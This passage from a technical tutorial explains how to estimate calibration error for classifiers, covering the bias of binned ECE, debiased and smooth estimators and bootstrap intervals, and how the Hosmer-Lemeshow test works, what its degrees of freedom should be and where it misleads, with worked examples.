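Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these biases by simulation. For each of ten image networks, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They could calculate the true error exactly from these curves. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves for each setting and compared the average estimate with the true error. Throughout, they measured error as the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

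Binned estimates of calibration error were too high in some settings and too low in others. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size, but it also depended on the true calibration curve, which an evaluator doesn't know.

Equal-size bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image data sets, though the advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where confidence was least skewed. Most image networks are highly confident about most images, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin. Averaging hides differences within that bin, and the other bins hold too few images to give reliable frequencies. Nixon and colleagues also observe that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically account for most of the ECE.

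Equal-size bins are therefore the better default, unless many predictions are tied or a particular range matters for a decision. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% needs to know how often the outcome occurs when predictions are close to 20%, but an equal-size bin there may stretch from 8% to 35%.

### Subtracting the noise

With squared gaps, one can estimate the noise and remove it. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, p(1 − p)/m. Since p is unknown, the corrected estimate uses the observed frequency o and subtracts

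o(1 − o)/(m − 1)

from the squared gap in each bin before averaging. The m − 1 makes the correction right on average, and each bin needs at least two cases. Meteorologists devised this estimator, and Kumar and colleagues brought it into machine learning.

For class 1 of the 30 cases, the average squared gap falls from 0.064 to 0.030, and its square root from 0.254 to 0.174. Chance alone would produce more than half of the original squared error. Three of the five bins end up with negative values, which are necessary. Raising them to zero would keep chance errors in one direction and discard those in the other, so the bias would return.

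Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate needs fewer cases. To come within 50% of the squared calibration error of a model with B distinct outputs, the uncorrected estimate needs a number of cases roughly proportional to B, while the corrected one needs a number proportional to √B. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the first number but only doubles the second. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they wanted to be confident that the error was below 1.5%. They could use a recalibrated model with 100 distinct outputs per class with the corrected estimate, but only 15 with the uncorrected one.

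The correction removes only noise, so errors in opposite directions can still cancel within a bin. Repeating the calculation with more bins helps to distinguish the two problems. If only the uncorrected figure rises, the extra error is probably noise. If the corrected figure rises too, real gaps were probably cancelling within the wider bins.

Absolute gaps have no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new frequencies for every bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed one, then subtract the average rise in ECE from the original ECE. This brought estimates closer to the truth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it a heuristic and offer no proof. It also leaves much of the bias when a model is perfectly calibrated, because the simulation starts from gaps that chance has already enlarged. In the example with 1,000 cases and ten bins, it lowers the average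 ECE only from 0.032 to about 0.019.

*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the error using a fitted recalibration function. For absolute gaps, this function only has to identify whether the true frequency at each score lies above or below that score. The estimate has no bias if the function gets every direction right. Otherwise, the bias depends on how large the gaps are at the scores it gets wrong, so mistakes where the model is nearly calibrated add little bias.

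### Letting the data set the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotone sweep, a method that does not require choosing the number of bins in advance. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises.

1. Sort the cases by score and divide them into two equal-size bins.
2. Check that the observed frequencies rise, or at least don't fall, from each bin to the next.
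3. Add a bin and check again.
4. At the first number of bins where a frequency falls, stop and compute the error with the previous number.

If the frequencies are 12%, 31%, 58% and 83% with four bins, and 10%, 24%, 51%, 49% and 96% with five, the sweep stops at four. The drop from 51% to 49% is taken as a sign that the bins have become too small.

In the simulations based on real networks, the sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the corrected estimator with equal-size bins (both presumably in percentage points). For perfectly calibrated models, the corrected estimator had the smaller bias. Both did better than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

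The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods to see which had the lowest error. The usual ECE agreed with their best estimate of the truth for three networks, and the sweep agreed with it for seven. But this comparison may overstate the sweep's accuracy, because all the curves they fitted rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes. If a model is badly wrong in one part of the scale, its true curve can fall as confidence rises, and the sweep would then stop early and hide the problem.

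Even the sweep needs a lot of data. When scores were spread evenly over the scale, it needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect an error of two percentage points, and with fewer than 500 cases it could reliably detect only errors above ten points. The method is still in use, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) relies on it for all its calibration figures.

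### Putting an interval on the estimate

The standard tool is the bootstrap, which Lane recommends when the distribution of a measure is unknown. One draws N cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a percentile interval.

This bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate varies, but it makes the bias worse because resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the test set. For the perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 cases and ten bins, the ECE averages 0.032 and the bootstrap values average about 0.045. Almost all of the bootstrap values are above zero, so the interval excludes the true value of zero.

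A better interval is centred on the corrected squared error and uses the bootstrap only to estimate the standard error. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side and can include zero. Kumar and colleagues derive their upper limits from the bootstrap variance in a similar way. If some patients appear in the test set several times, the bootstrap should resample whole patients, because cases from the same patient are not independent.

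It also helps to give an interval for the frequency in each bin. In the fourth bin of the 30 cases, two of seven cases belong to class 1. The Wilson interval, which works tolerably well for small samples, runs from 8% to 64%. The mean prediction was 77%, so this bin is suspicious even with so few cases. (Resampling can also serve as a test of whether a model is calibrated at all, which is a separate use.)

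*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), a good example of current reporting, uses ten equal-width bins for its main results. It also reports results with equal-size bins, a smoothed ECE without bins, and bootstrap percentile intervals. Agreement between several estimators is reassuring, but they can all be biased upward.

### When a tiny change moves the error by half

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a small change in the predictions can change the ECE a lot. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a model predicts 0.49 whenever it is going to happen and 0.51 whenever it isn't. The event's frequency is 100% at 0.49 and zero at 0.51, so the ECE is 0.51. Changing every prediction by 0.01, to a constant 0.5, makes the ECE zero.

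Whether the binned ECE shows this jump depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions and the binned ECE is 0.51. With 15 bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and it is zero. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a mirror image of this example and argue that the problem matters in practice. A neural network may give every case a different score, and then the ECE can greatly overstate how far the network is from being calibrated.

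They propose measuring that distance directly. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = minimum over all calibrated models g of the average of |g(X) − f(X)|.

Strictly, the distance is the greatest lower bound, in case no model attains the minimum. In the example it is at most 0.01. It never exceeds the ECE, because replacing each prediction with the true frequency at that score gives a calibrated model and changes the predictions by exactly the ECE on average. The distance also has no jumps. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that if two models' predictions differ by 0.01 on average, their distances differ by at most 0.01.

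The distance to the nearest calibrated model is hard to compute because that model may treat two cases differently even if their scores are the same. Predictions and outcomes alone therefore don't determine the distance, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on them can do no better than a quadratic approximation. Ignoring constants, a value of 0.01 might mean a distance anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1. They call a measure consistent if powers of the true distance bound it from above and below, and the ECE does not meet this definition.

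The smooth calibration error is one consistent measure in the weighted family that Gopalan and colleagues describe. It requires that the auditor's weights change by no more than the score does. In the example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, which limits the error to about 0.005.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that anyone who keeps bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting error estimate. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, because moving each prediction to the event frequency in its bin makes the model calibrated, and no prediction has to move further than the bin's gap plus its width. With ten bins, however, the added width is 0.1, which is more than the whole error of many models, so the bound is valid but not very informative.

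SmoothECE, a later measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with a moving average. At each point on the scale, it averages the differences between outcomes and predictions, giving nearby cases more weight. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, weighting each by the number of cases at that point. As Lane explains, the width of the averaging window is set equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. In the example, SmoothECE is about 0.064, above the distance of 0.01 but far below the ECE.

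The method also produces a smoothed reliability diagram. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew one beside an ordinary binned diagram, and the two mostly agreed. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found it harder to compare two recalibration methods using a smoothed diagram, because it doesn't show how well the predictions separate the cases.

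### Can a measure be both testable and useful for decisions?

A small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which an event happens 75% of the time. A model predicts 0.74 when the event will happen and 0.76 when it won't, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. Suppose the loss is 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a missed event, so that the best policy is to act when the probability is at least 0.75. A user who follows the model acts only when the event won't happen, and has an average loss of 0.375. Always acting would halve that loss, and doing the opposite of what the user did would reduce it to zero.

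The ECE of about 0.385 does serve as a warning here. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions, and the ECE has this property. With costs on this scale, a user who takes the predictions at face value loses at most the ECE compared with the best rule based on the same scores.

The ECE fails their other requirement, that a measure be testable, or possible to estimate reliably from a finite sample. When every case has its own score, binning cannot reveal the true frequency at each score. They prove that any procedure guaranteed to produce a low ECE, whatever the data, must return a model that mostly gives a limited number of distinct predictions. Ordinary logistic regression therefore cannot offer this guarantee.

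Their compromise, the cutoff calibration error, works like the utility calibration error but uses the predictions themselves. It is the largest total difference between outcomes and predictions in any range of predictions, divided by the number of cases. For class 1 of the 30 cases, the largest difference is in the range from 0.4 to 0.8. The predictions there add up to 8.3, but only four of the cases there belong to class 1, so the error is 4.3/30, or 0.143.

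When a user applies a threshold to the predictions, their loss exceeds that of the best rule that is monotone in the score by at most twice the cutoff error. This comparison excludes rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%, as well as the reversed rule that would have had zero loss in the example above.

The estimate has an error guarantee for any sample size, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With 10,000 cases, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.22 of the true value with 95% probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with the same probability would take about five million cases. Typical errors should be much smaller than these bounds because the constants come from a worst-case proof, so a bootstrap is more informative.

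Work in 2026 has refined both sides of this question:

- Rossellini and colleagues treat the distance from calibration as testable. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) shows that this needs a qualification. Computing the exact distance is NP-hard in general, and the number of cases needed to estimate it must grow at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs. What one can estimate efficiently is a lower version of the distance that depends only on predictions and outcomes.
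- *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) compares measures against every possible rule, monotone or not. The smooth calibration error protects users only after one takes its square root, so a value of 0.01 allows an avoidable loss of the order of 0.1. The cutoff error has a similar weakness. A new measure, the smoothed calibration decision loss, comes close to the best achievable combination of the two properties, provided users respond to the predictions through a specified rule.
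- *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE and proves that it is both testable and actionable.

The answer to the title's question is therefore yes, if one specifies which decisions the guarantee covers. None of these measures has yet replaced binned ECE in ordinary reporting.

### Confidence ECE and class-wise ECE

Confidence ECE and class-wise ECE both consist of yes/no checks, so all these problems carry over. Noise is much worse for class-wise ECE. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be tested on 10,000 cases from 100 equally common classes, always giving its top class a probability of 0.9 and spreading the remaining 0.1 evenly over the others. Its confidence ECE would average 0.0024 by chance. For each class, the model gives a probability of 0.9 in only 100 cases, and about ten more cases of that class are scattered among the other 9,900. The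 errors for all 100 classes add up to about 0.049, which is 20 times the confidence ECE.

Dividing by 100 to get the usual average gives 0.0005, which looks excellent but is still all noise. Class-wise ECE therefore needs its own noise floor, calculated for the same classes and bins. Top-label ECE needs one too, because it also splits the cases by class.

Cancellation is the greater worry for confidence ECE, because errors in different classes can offset each other, as they did in the hospital example. It can also affect class-wise ECE when equal-size bins put all the non-negligible probabilities for a rare class into one wide bin. Adding a few bins above a fixed probability, chosen before seeing the outcomes, can then help.

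## Running the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and comparing it with binned calibration error

A noise floor estimates the ECE that chance alone would produce, but it is not a formal test. For yes/no outcomes in medicine, the usual formal test is the Hosmer-Lemeshow (HL) test, which David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) state its null hypothesis, which is that the predictions meet the yes/no definition of calibration. The HL test compares groups of cases much as a binned ECE does, so both can be computed from the same table.

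### Why the ordinary chi-square test fails

The older check on a logistic regression is Pearson's chi-square test. It groups cases with identical predictor values, such as all smokers aged 30, and compares the observed and expected numbers of events in each group. If the groups are large, each count is approximately normal and the squared differences follow a chi-square distribution.

The Pearson test's chi-square approximation needs many cases for each combination of predictor values, not just many cases overall, as Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*. A continuous predictor usually leaves too few cases per combination. The manual page for Stata's *estat gof* command, which runs the Pearson and Hosmer-Lemeshow tests, uses data on 189 births to model whether birth weight is below 2,500 grams. The predictors include the mother's age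 and weight, and the births have 182 different combinations of predictor values. More data would not help much, because most new cases would bring a new combination.

When each case is its own set, Pearson's statistic is the sum of (y − p)²/(p(1 − p)). A case with the event adds (1 − p)/p, and a case without it adds p/(1 − p). Suppose the model gives everyone the overall event rate p. The Np cases with the event then add N(1 − p), and the N(1 − p) cases without it add Np. The statistic therefore equals N for any data, even when there are large differences between patients that the model's predictions don't reflect.

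If predictions vary, the statistic varies too, but it doesn't follow a chi-square distribution. For a correct p, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4. That variance is 0 at p = 0.5 and 7.1 at p = 0.1, while a squared standard normal variable has a variance of 2. The test may therefore reject far too rarely or far too often, depending on how close the predictions are to 0.5. *A comparison of goodness-of-fit tests for the logistic regression model* (Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues, 1997) concludes that the p-value "has no value" here. Stata's manual uses milder wording ("questionable but not necessarily inappropriate"), but the variances above support the stronger conclusion.

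### The procedure

Hosmer and Lemeshow's solution was to group cases by predicted risk instead of by predictor values.

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability.
2. Cut the list into ten groups of equal size, often called deciles of risk.
3. Count the events and the non-events in each group.
4. Add up the predicted probabilities in each group to get its expected number of events. The rest of the group is its expected number of non-events.
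5. For events and non-events separately, compute (O − E)²/E, where O is the observed count and E the expected one. Add up all 20 results.
6. Compare the total with a chi-square distribution to get a p-value.

Stata prints the following counts for the 189 births. The last column adds the two terms for each group.

| Group | Highest predicted risk | Births | Expected events | Observed events | Contribution |
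|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 19 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 19 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 19 | 3.2 | 6 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 19 | 4.3 | 1 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 0.279 | 19 | 4.9 | 7 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 19 | 5.6 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.387 | 19 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 19 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.594 | 19 | 10.3 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.839 | 18 | 12.8 | 13 | 0.01 |

The total is 9.65 before rounding. With eight degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.29, so the test does not reject the model. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from groups 3 and 4, whose errors have opposite signs.

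Ten groups is a compromise between too few and too many. Fagerland and Hosmer (2017), in *How to test for goodness of fit in ordinal logistic regression models*, warn that with fewer than about six groups, the cases within each group differ too much and the test may have little power. With too many groups, the expected counts become too small for the chi-square approximation. A common minimum for each expected count is five, and half the groups in the births table have fewer than five expected events.

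The test needs a rule for grouping cases with tied predictions. Stata keeps cases with the same predicted risk in one group, as does the SAS program described in the SAS Institute's *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test* (1999), so their groups can differ in size. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, also accept splitting ties at random. They warn against sorting tied cases by outcome, because a group boundary can then put the events on one side and the non-events on the other. In a data set on beetles, sorting by outcome produced a p-value below 0.0000001, while random orderings gave 0.006 or more. Fagerland and Hosmer's program for ordered outcomes still sorts ties by outcome.

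### Equal-size groups and fixed cut-points

Hosmer and Lemeshow also described a version with fixed cut-points, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Choosing between the two versions is the same as choosing between equal-size and equal-width bins for an ECE. Equal-size groups are the usual choice. Hosmer and colleagues call the equal-size statistic C and the fixed cut-point statistic H, but Silva Filho and colleagues use H for the equal-size version, so the letter alone doesn't identify which version was used.

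Fixed cut-points keep the same meaning across data sets, but some groups may be nearly or completely empty. Ambler's *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness of fit test* describes a Stata program that computes both versions. In its example, no prediction is below 0.10 or above 0.72, so three of the ten fixed groups are empty. Only the occupied groups count towards the degrees of freedom.

### Degrees of freedom

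In external validation, the model's coefficients were estimated without the new outcomes. The difference between observed and expected events can therefore vary freely in every group, so the test has g degrees of freedom for g groups. If the same data were used to fit the model, the usual number is g − 2.

The intercept in a fitted logistic regression makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events. In the births table, the expected and observed events both total 59, so any nine of the ten differences between them determine the last one. The fit also makes the prediction errors add up to zero when each is multiplied by the case's predicted log-odds. Group totals satisfy this second condition only approximately, because predictions vary within a group.

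Ebrahim and colleagues show that the first condition removes exactly one degree of freedom and the second removes almost one. In their five simulated designs with ten groups, the theoretical average of the statistic for a correct model was between 7.57 and 8.00, compared with 8 for a chi-square variable with eight degrees of freedom.

The g − 2 rule is therefore an approximation. Surjanovic, Lockhart and Loughin (2023), in *A generalized Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test*, set out the theory behind it. If the model has d coefficients, including the intercept, the statistic in large samples behaves like the sum of two parts:

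- a chi-square variable with g − d degrees of freedom
- d further squared normal variables, each with a weight that depends on the model and the data.

Hosmer and Lemeshow found by simulation that the second part roughly follows a chi-square distribution with d − 2 degrees of freedom. Adding the first part's degrees of freedom gives a total of g − 2. The theory requires more groups than coefficients, which users often overlook. The births model narrowly meets this requirement, with ten groups and nine coefficients.

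Later simulations mostly support the rule. In *Evaluation of the Hosmer-Lemeshow global goodness-of-fit statistic*, Petersen simulated 23 situations with 500 regressions each and found the statistic adequate for significance tests in most of them. However, Surjanovic and colleagues found settings where the approximation is poor in finite samples.

Using the wrong number of degrees of freedom changes the false alarm rate. With ten groups, using eight degrees of freedom in external validation raises the rate from 5% to about 11%, while using ten on the fitting data lowers it to about 2%. In Stata, the user has to request the external version with the "outsample" option.

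*Risk factors analysis and risk prediction model establishment for heterotopic ossification*, a study of abnormal bone growth after elbow surgery, may contain this mistake. It reports a statistic of 5.874 and a p-value of 0.663 in its external validation, which matches eight degrees of freedom. If there were ten groups, the test should have used ten degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of 0.83. The test would not have rejected the model either way.

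Whether the data are new can matter much more than two degrees of freedom. In another example, Stata fits the births model to a random half of the data:

| Data | Births | HL statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 94 | 5.64 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Held out | 95 | 29.30 | 10 | 0.0011 |

Among the held-out births, the six lowest-risk groups had 15 events, while the model predicted 6.6. The two highest-risk groups had nine, while the model predicted 13.1. Predictions that are too low at low risk and too high at high risk are typical of an overfitted model. The second condition above almost completely rules out this pattern on the fitting data, so detecting it requires new data. The p-value is only approximate, because every held-out group has an expected count below five for events or non-events.

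### From the HL statistic to ECE

A little algebra shows how the HL statistic relates to ECE. In a group of n cases with mean prediction p, the expected counts are np events and n(1 − p) non-events. Each extra event means one non-event fewer, so both terms contain the same squared difference, (O − np)², where O is the number of events. Adding them gives

(O − np)² × [1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p))] = (O − np)² / (np(1 − p)).

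Some software and papers use this one-term form, which gives the same result. The gap in an ECE is the observed frequency minus the mean prediction, so O − np equals n × gap, and the group contributes n × gap²/(p(1 − p)). If group m holds a share wₘ of all N cases, then

HL = N × Σₘ wₘ gapₘ² / (pₘ(1 − pₘ))

ECE = Σₘ wₘ |gapₘ|.

Here are both calculations for five groups of 200 cases:

| Mean prediction | Expected events | Observed events | Gap | Added to ECE | Added to HL |
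|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26 | +0.03 | 0.006 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 44 | +0.02 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 66 | +0.03 | 0.006 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92 | −0.04 | 0.008 | 1.28 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 132 | −0.04 | 0.008 | 1.52 |
| Total | 360 | 360 | | 0.032 | 6.16 |

The HL statistic squares the gaps, so large gaps influence it more than they influence the ECE. Doubling every gap doubles the ECE but quadruples the HL statistic. For class 1 in the 30 cases, using the same five equal-width bins as before, the bin with two class 1 cases out of seven accounts for 60% of the ECE but 84% of the HL statistic of 11.1.

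HL also gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. In the table, the gap of 0.03 at a prediction of 0.1 adds more to HL than the gap of 0.04 at 0.5. Observed frequencies vary less by chance near the ends of the scale, so a gap of the same size is stronger evidence of miscalibration there. The same gap adds 2.8 times as much to HL at 0.1 as at 0.5, and 25 times as much at 0.01.

The factor N makes HL grow with the sample size. With ten times as many cases and the same observed frequencies, the ECE would still be 0.032 but HL would be 61.6.

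The two results also measure different things. An ECE of 0.032 means that the groups' predictions are off by 3.2 percentage points on average. An HL statistic of 6.16 has no such direct meaning and has to be converted to a p-value. If the 1,000 cases are new, the test has five degrees of freedom and the p-value is about 0.29. If the cases were used to fit the model, the test has three degrees of freedom and the p-value is about 0.10. The second p-value is mainly for comparison here, because the low predictions are too low and the high ones too high, a pattern that a logistic regression would hardly show on the data used to fit it.

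Both measures suggest that chance could explain much of the mismatch. A perfectly calibrated model would average an HL statistic of 5 and an ECE of about 0.024 on new data with these groups.

### What "not rejected" means

A p-value of 0.29 means that a calibrated model would give a statistic of at least 6.16 in about 29% of such samples. It does not mean there is a 29% chance that the model is calibrated, and it does not show that the gaps are zero. If the observed frequencies in the table were the true risks, patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, would really have a risk of 13%. The test would detect this miscalibration in only about half of new samples of 1,000 patients.

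Clinical papers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of good calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, treats a p-value above 0.05 as "acceptance of the null hypothesis". Thirteen of its 17 models for predicting death pass by this standard. One of them has a p-value of 0.48 but only two degrees of freedom, so under the g − 2 rule the test compared four groups. The study of bone growth likewise takes a p-value of 0.610 as evidence of good calibration. Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, use the term "reverse p-hacking" for validating a model, deliberately or not, with a test that has little power to reject it.

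The p-value is also a poor way to rank models, because a small sample or a constant prediction can produce a p-value of 0.8 as easily as a good model can.

The result does set a limit on the measured ECE. Since p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, HL is at least 4N times the average squared gap. The average squared gap is at least as large as the square of the average gap, so HL is at least 4N × ECE². Rearranged, this gives

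ECE ≤ ½ × √(HL/N).

This limit is useful when a paper reports only the HL statistic and the number of cases. For the 189 births, the limit is 0.113 and the actual ECE is 0.069. In external validation with ten groups, the test rejects at the 5% level if HL exceeds 18.31. If it does not reject, the ECE can be as high as 0.21 with 100 cases, 0.068 with 1,000 and 0.021 with 10,000. These limits apply to the ECE computed on the same groups and cases as HL. The true error may be larger, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel within a group.

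### More than two classes

*Multinomial goodness‐of‐fit tests for logistic regression models* (Fagerland, Hosmer and Bofin, 2008) extends the test to outcomes with c classes. The analyst picks one class as the reference and sorts the cases by 1 minus the predicted probability of that class. The analyst then divides the sorted cases into g equal-size groups and finds the observed (O) and expected (E) number of cases of each class in each group. The statistic is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all g × c cells. For a model fitted on the same data, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (g − 2)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. With two classes, this is the ordinary HL test.

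Silva Filho and colleagues apply the test to the 30 cases, with class 1 as the reference and five groups. Ties make the groups unequal in size. Each cell below gives the observed count followed by the expected count.

| Class 1 probability | Cases | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 7 | 3 / 5.9 | 1 / 0.7 | 3 / 0.4 | 18.45 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 2 / 3.1 | 2 / 0.6 | 1 / 1.3 | 3.73 |
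| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7 | 3 / 2.47 | 3 / 1.77 | 1 / 2.77 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 7 | 2 / 1.1 | 3 / 3.1 | 2 / 2.8 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1.2 | 3 / 2.8 | 0.05 |

The total is 25.3. With (5 − 2) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.0003. The formula printed in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues counts each cell's term twice, which would double the total to 50.6. Their calculation counts it once, as does the formula that Fagerland and Hosmer print.

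The small p-value depends heavily on three cases of class 3 in a single cell, where the model predicted 0.4. That cell contributes 16.9 of the total statistic of 25.3. The other cells add up to 8.4, which would give a p-value of 0.21 on six degrees of freedom, although dropping a cell after seeing the data is not a valid test.

The chi-square approximation exaggerates how unlikely that cell is. If the predictions were right, the group would contain three class 3 cases about 0.2% of the time, but a squared standard normal variable exceeds 16.9 only about 0.004% of the time. *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* warns that low expected counts can affect the HL test, and 14 of the 15 cells here have expected counts below five.

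The degrees of freedom are also debatable, because using six assumes that the model was fitted to these 30 cases. For predictions made in advance, each group has two free counts, which gives at most ten degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.005. Rejecting calibration is still correct here, because case 21, one of the three class 3 cases, had a predicted probability of exactly zero for that class. In simulations by Fagerland and colleagues, the test had low power with 100 cases and satisfactory power with 400, so Silva Filho and colleagues offer their calculation only as an illustration.

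They describe the test as one of class-wise calibration, but it sorts the cases by only one class's probability. Suppose a model gives two predictions equally often:

| Prediction | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |

With class 1 as the reference, every case has the same predicted probability of 0.2 for that class, so all the cases fall into one group. In that group, the average prediction and the true frequency are both 0.4 for classes 2 and 3, so the test detects no error, even though both classes fail the class-wise check by 20 percentage points. Making class 2 the reference would put the two predictions in separate groups and reveal the error.

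## When the Hosmer-Lemeshow test misleads

An HL p-value depends on the model's calibration, but also on the rule for forming groups, the number of cases and the number of coefficients in the model. These other factors sometimes change the p-value enough to reverse the test's conclusion.

### One model, six p-values

In their 1997 article in *Statistics in Medicine*, Hosmer, Hosmer, le Cessie and Lemeshow gave six statistics packages the same job. Each package fitted a logistic regression to the 189 births, using a smaller model than the one in Stata's manual, with only the mother's age, weight, race and smoking as predictors. Each then ran the HL test with ten groups. All six found the same coefficients, but no two found the same HL statistic:

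| Package | HL statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BMDP | 18.11 | 0.020 |
| SYSTAT | 14.70 | 0.065 |
| LogXact | 13.08 | 0.109 |
| Stata | 12.59 | 0.127 |
| Statistix | 12.11 | 0.147 |
| SAS | 11.83 | 0.159 |

At the 5% level, a BMDP user would have rejected a model that users of the other five packages would have kept. The results differed because the packages had different rules for where to divide the cases into tenths. Ties did not cause the difference, because Hosmer and colleagues had broken them by adding a small random number to every age and weight.

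A boundary can matter this much because each group has so few events. In the table from Stata's manual, group 3 had six events against an expected 3.2, and group 4 had one against an expected 4.3. Suppose a low-weight birth at the top of group 3 swapped places with a normal-weight birth at the bottom of group 4. Both births have a predicted risk of about 0.2, so the expected counts would hardly change. But the observed counts would become five and two, the statistic would fall from 9.65 to about 6.2, and the p-value would rise from 0.29 to 0.62.

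Changing the number of groups moves every boundary. In *Why I Don't Trust the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Logistic Regression*, a 2013 post for Statistical Horizons, Paul Allison tests a model that predicts which of 753 women are in the labour force. The p-value is 0.0499 with ten groups, 0.11 with nine and 0.64 with eleven.

Allison then changes the model. Adding the square of work experience clearly improves it (the new term has a p-value of 0.002), yet the HL p-value with nine groups falls from 0.11 to 0.06. Adding a useless product of education and experience, with a p-value of 0.68, raises the HL p-value with ten groups from 0.05 to 0.33. Each new term changes the predictions and therefore the order of the cases, so some cases move to a different group. Testing the term itself is a better way to decide whether it belongs in the model.

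Reversals like Allison's don't always happen. Yang and Yang tested nine published models with every number of groups from 5 to 16, and no model's p-value crossed the 5% threshold. The p-values still varied, in many cases by as much as 0.6.

The practical solution is to choose the software and the number of groups before looking at any results, and to report both with the table of observed and expected counts. Trying several groupings and reporting the most flattering one makes the p-value meaningless. Readers often can't tell whether this happened, since none of the seven papers behind those nine models reported the number of groups. Henzi and colleagues avoid fixed groups with a test based on "e-values", one of the alternatives in the next section.

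### Too few cases

Hosmer and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 artificial data sets per setting. When the fitted model was correct, the HL test with ten equal-size groups rejected it between 3.2% and 6.4% of the time, which is close to the intended 5%.

They then made the model wrong in a known way. The data had one predictor, x, spread evenly from −3 to 3. The true log-odds followed a curve in x, but the fitted model allowed only a straight line. The true risk was always 5% at x = −1.5 and 95% at x = 3, and the risk at x = −3 determined how strongly the curve bent. A straight line through the first two points would put that risk at 0.7%, so the fitted model in the first row is almost right. The other columns show how often the test rejected, in per cent:

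| True risk at x = −3 | Equal-size groups, 100 cases | Equal-size groups, 500 cases | Fixed cut-points, 100 cases | Fixed cut-points, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 29.1 | 80.0 | 8.6 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 52.6 | 97.0 | 7.2 | 77.0 |
| 20% | 77.2 | 100 | 25.0 | 98 |
| 40% | 94.9 | 100 | 62.8 | 100 |

In the second row, the true risk is about 5% from x = −3 to x = −1.5, but the fitted risk falls towards 1% as x decreases. With 100 cases, the test misses this error seven times out of ten.

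Fixed cut-points do much worse. More than a third of the cases in the second row have a predicted risk below 10%, so they all fall into one group. Within that group, the lowest predictions are too low and the highest are too high, so the errors largely cancel.

With only one predictor, each predicted risk belongs to a single value of x, so a wrong curve means wrong probabilities and the test is missing real miscalibration here. But the main cause is the small sample, because none of the nine tests compared detected this error more than 36% of the time with 100 cases.

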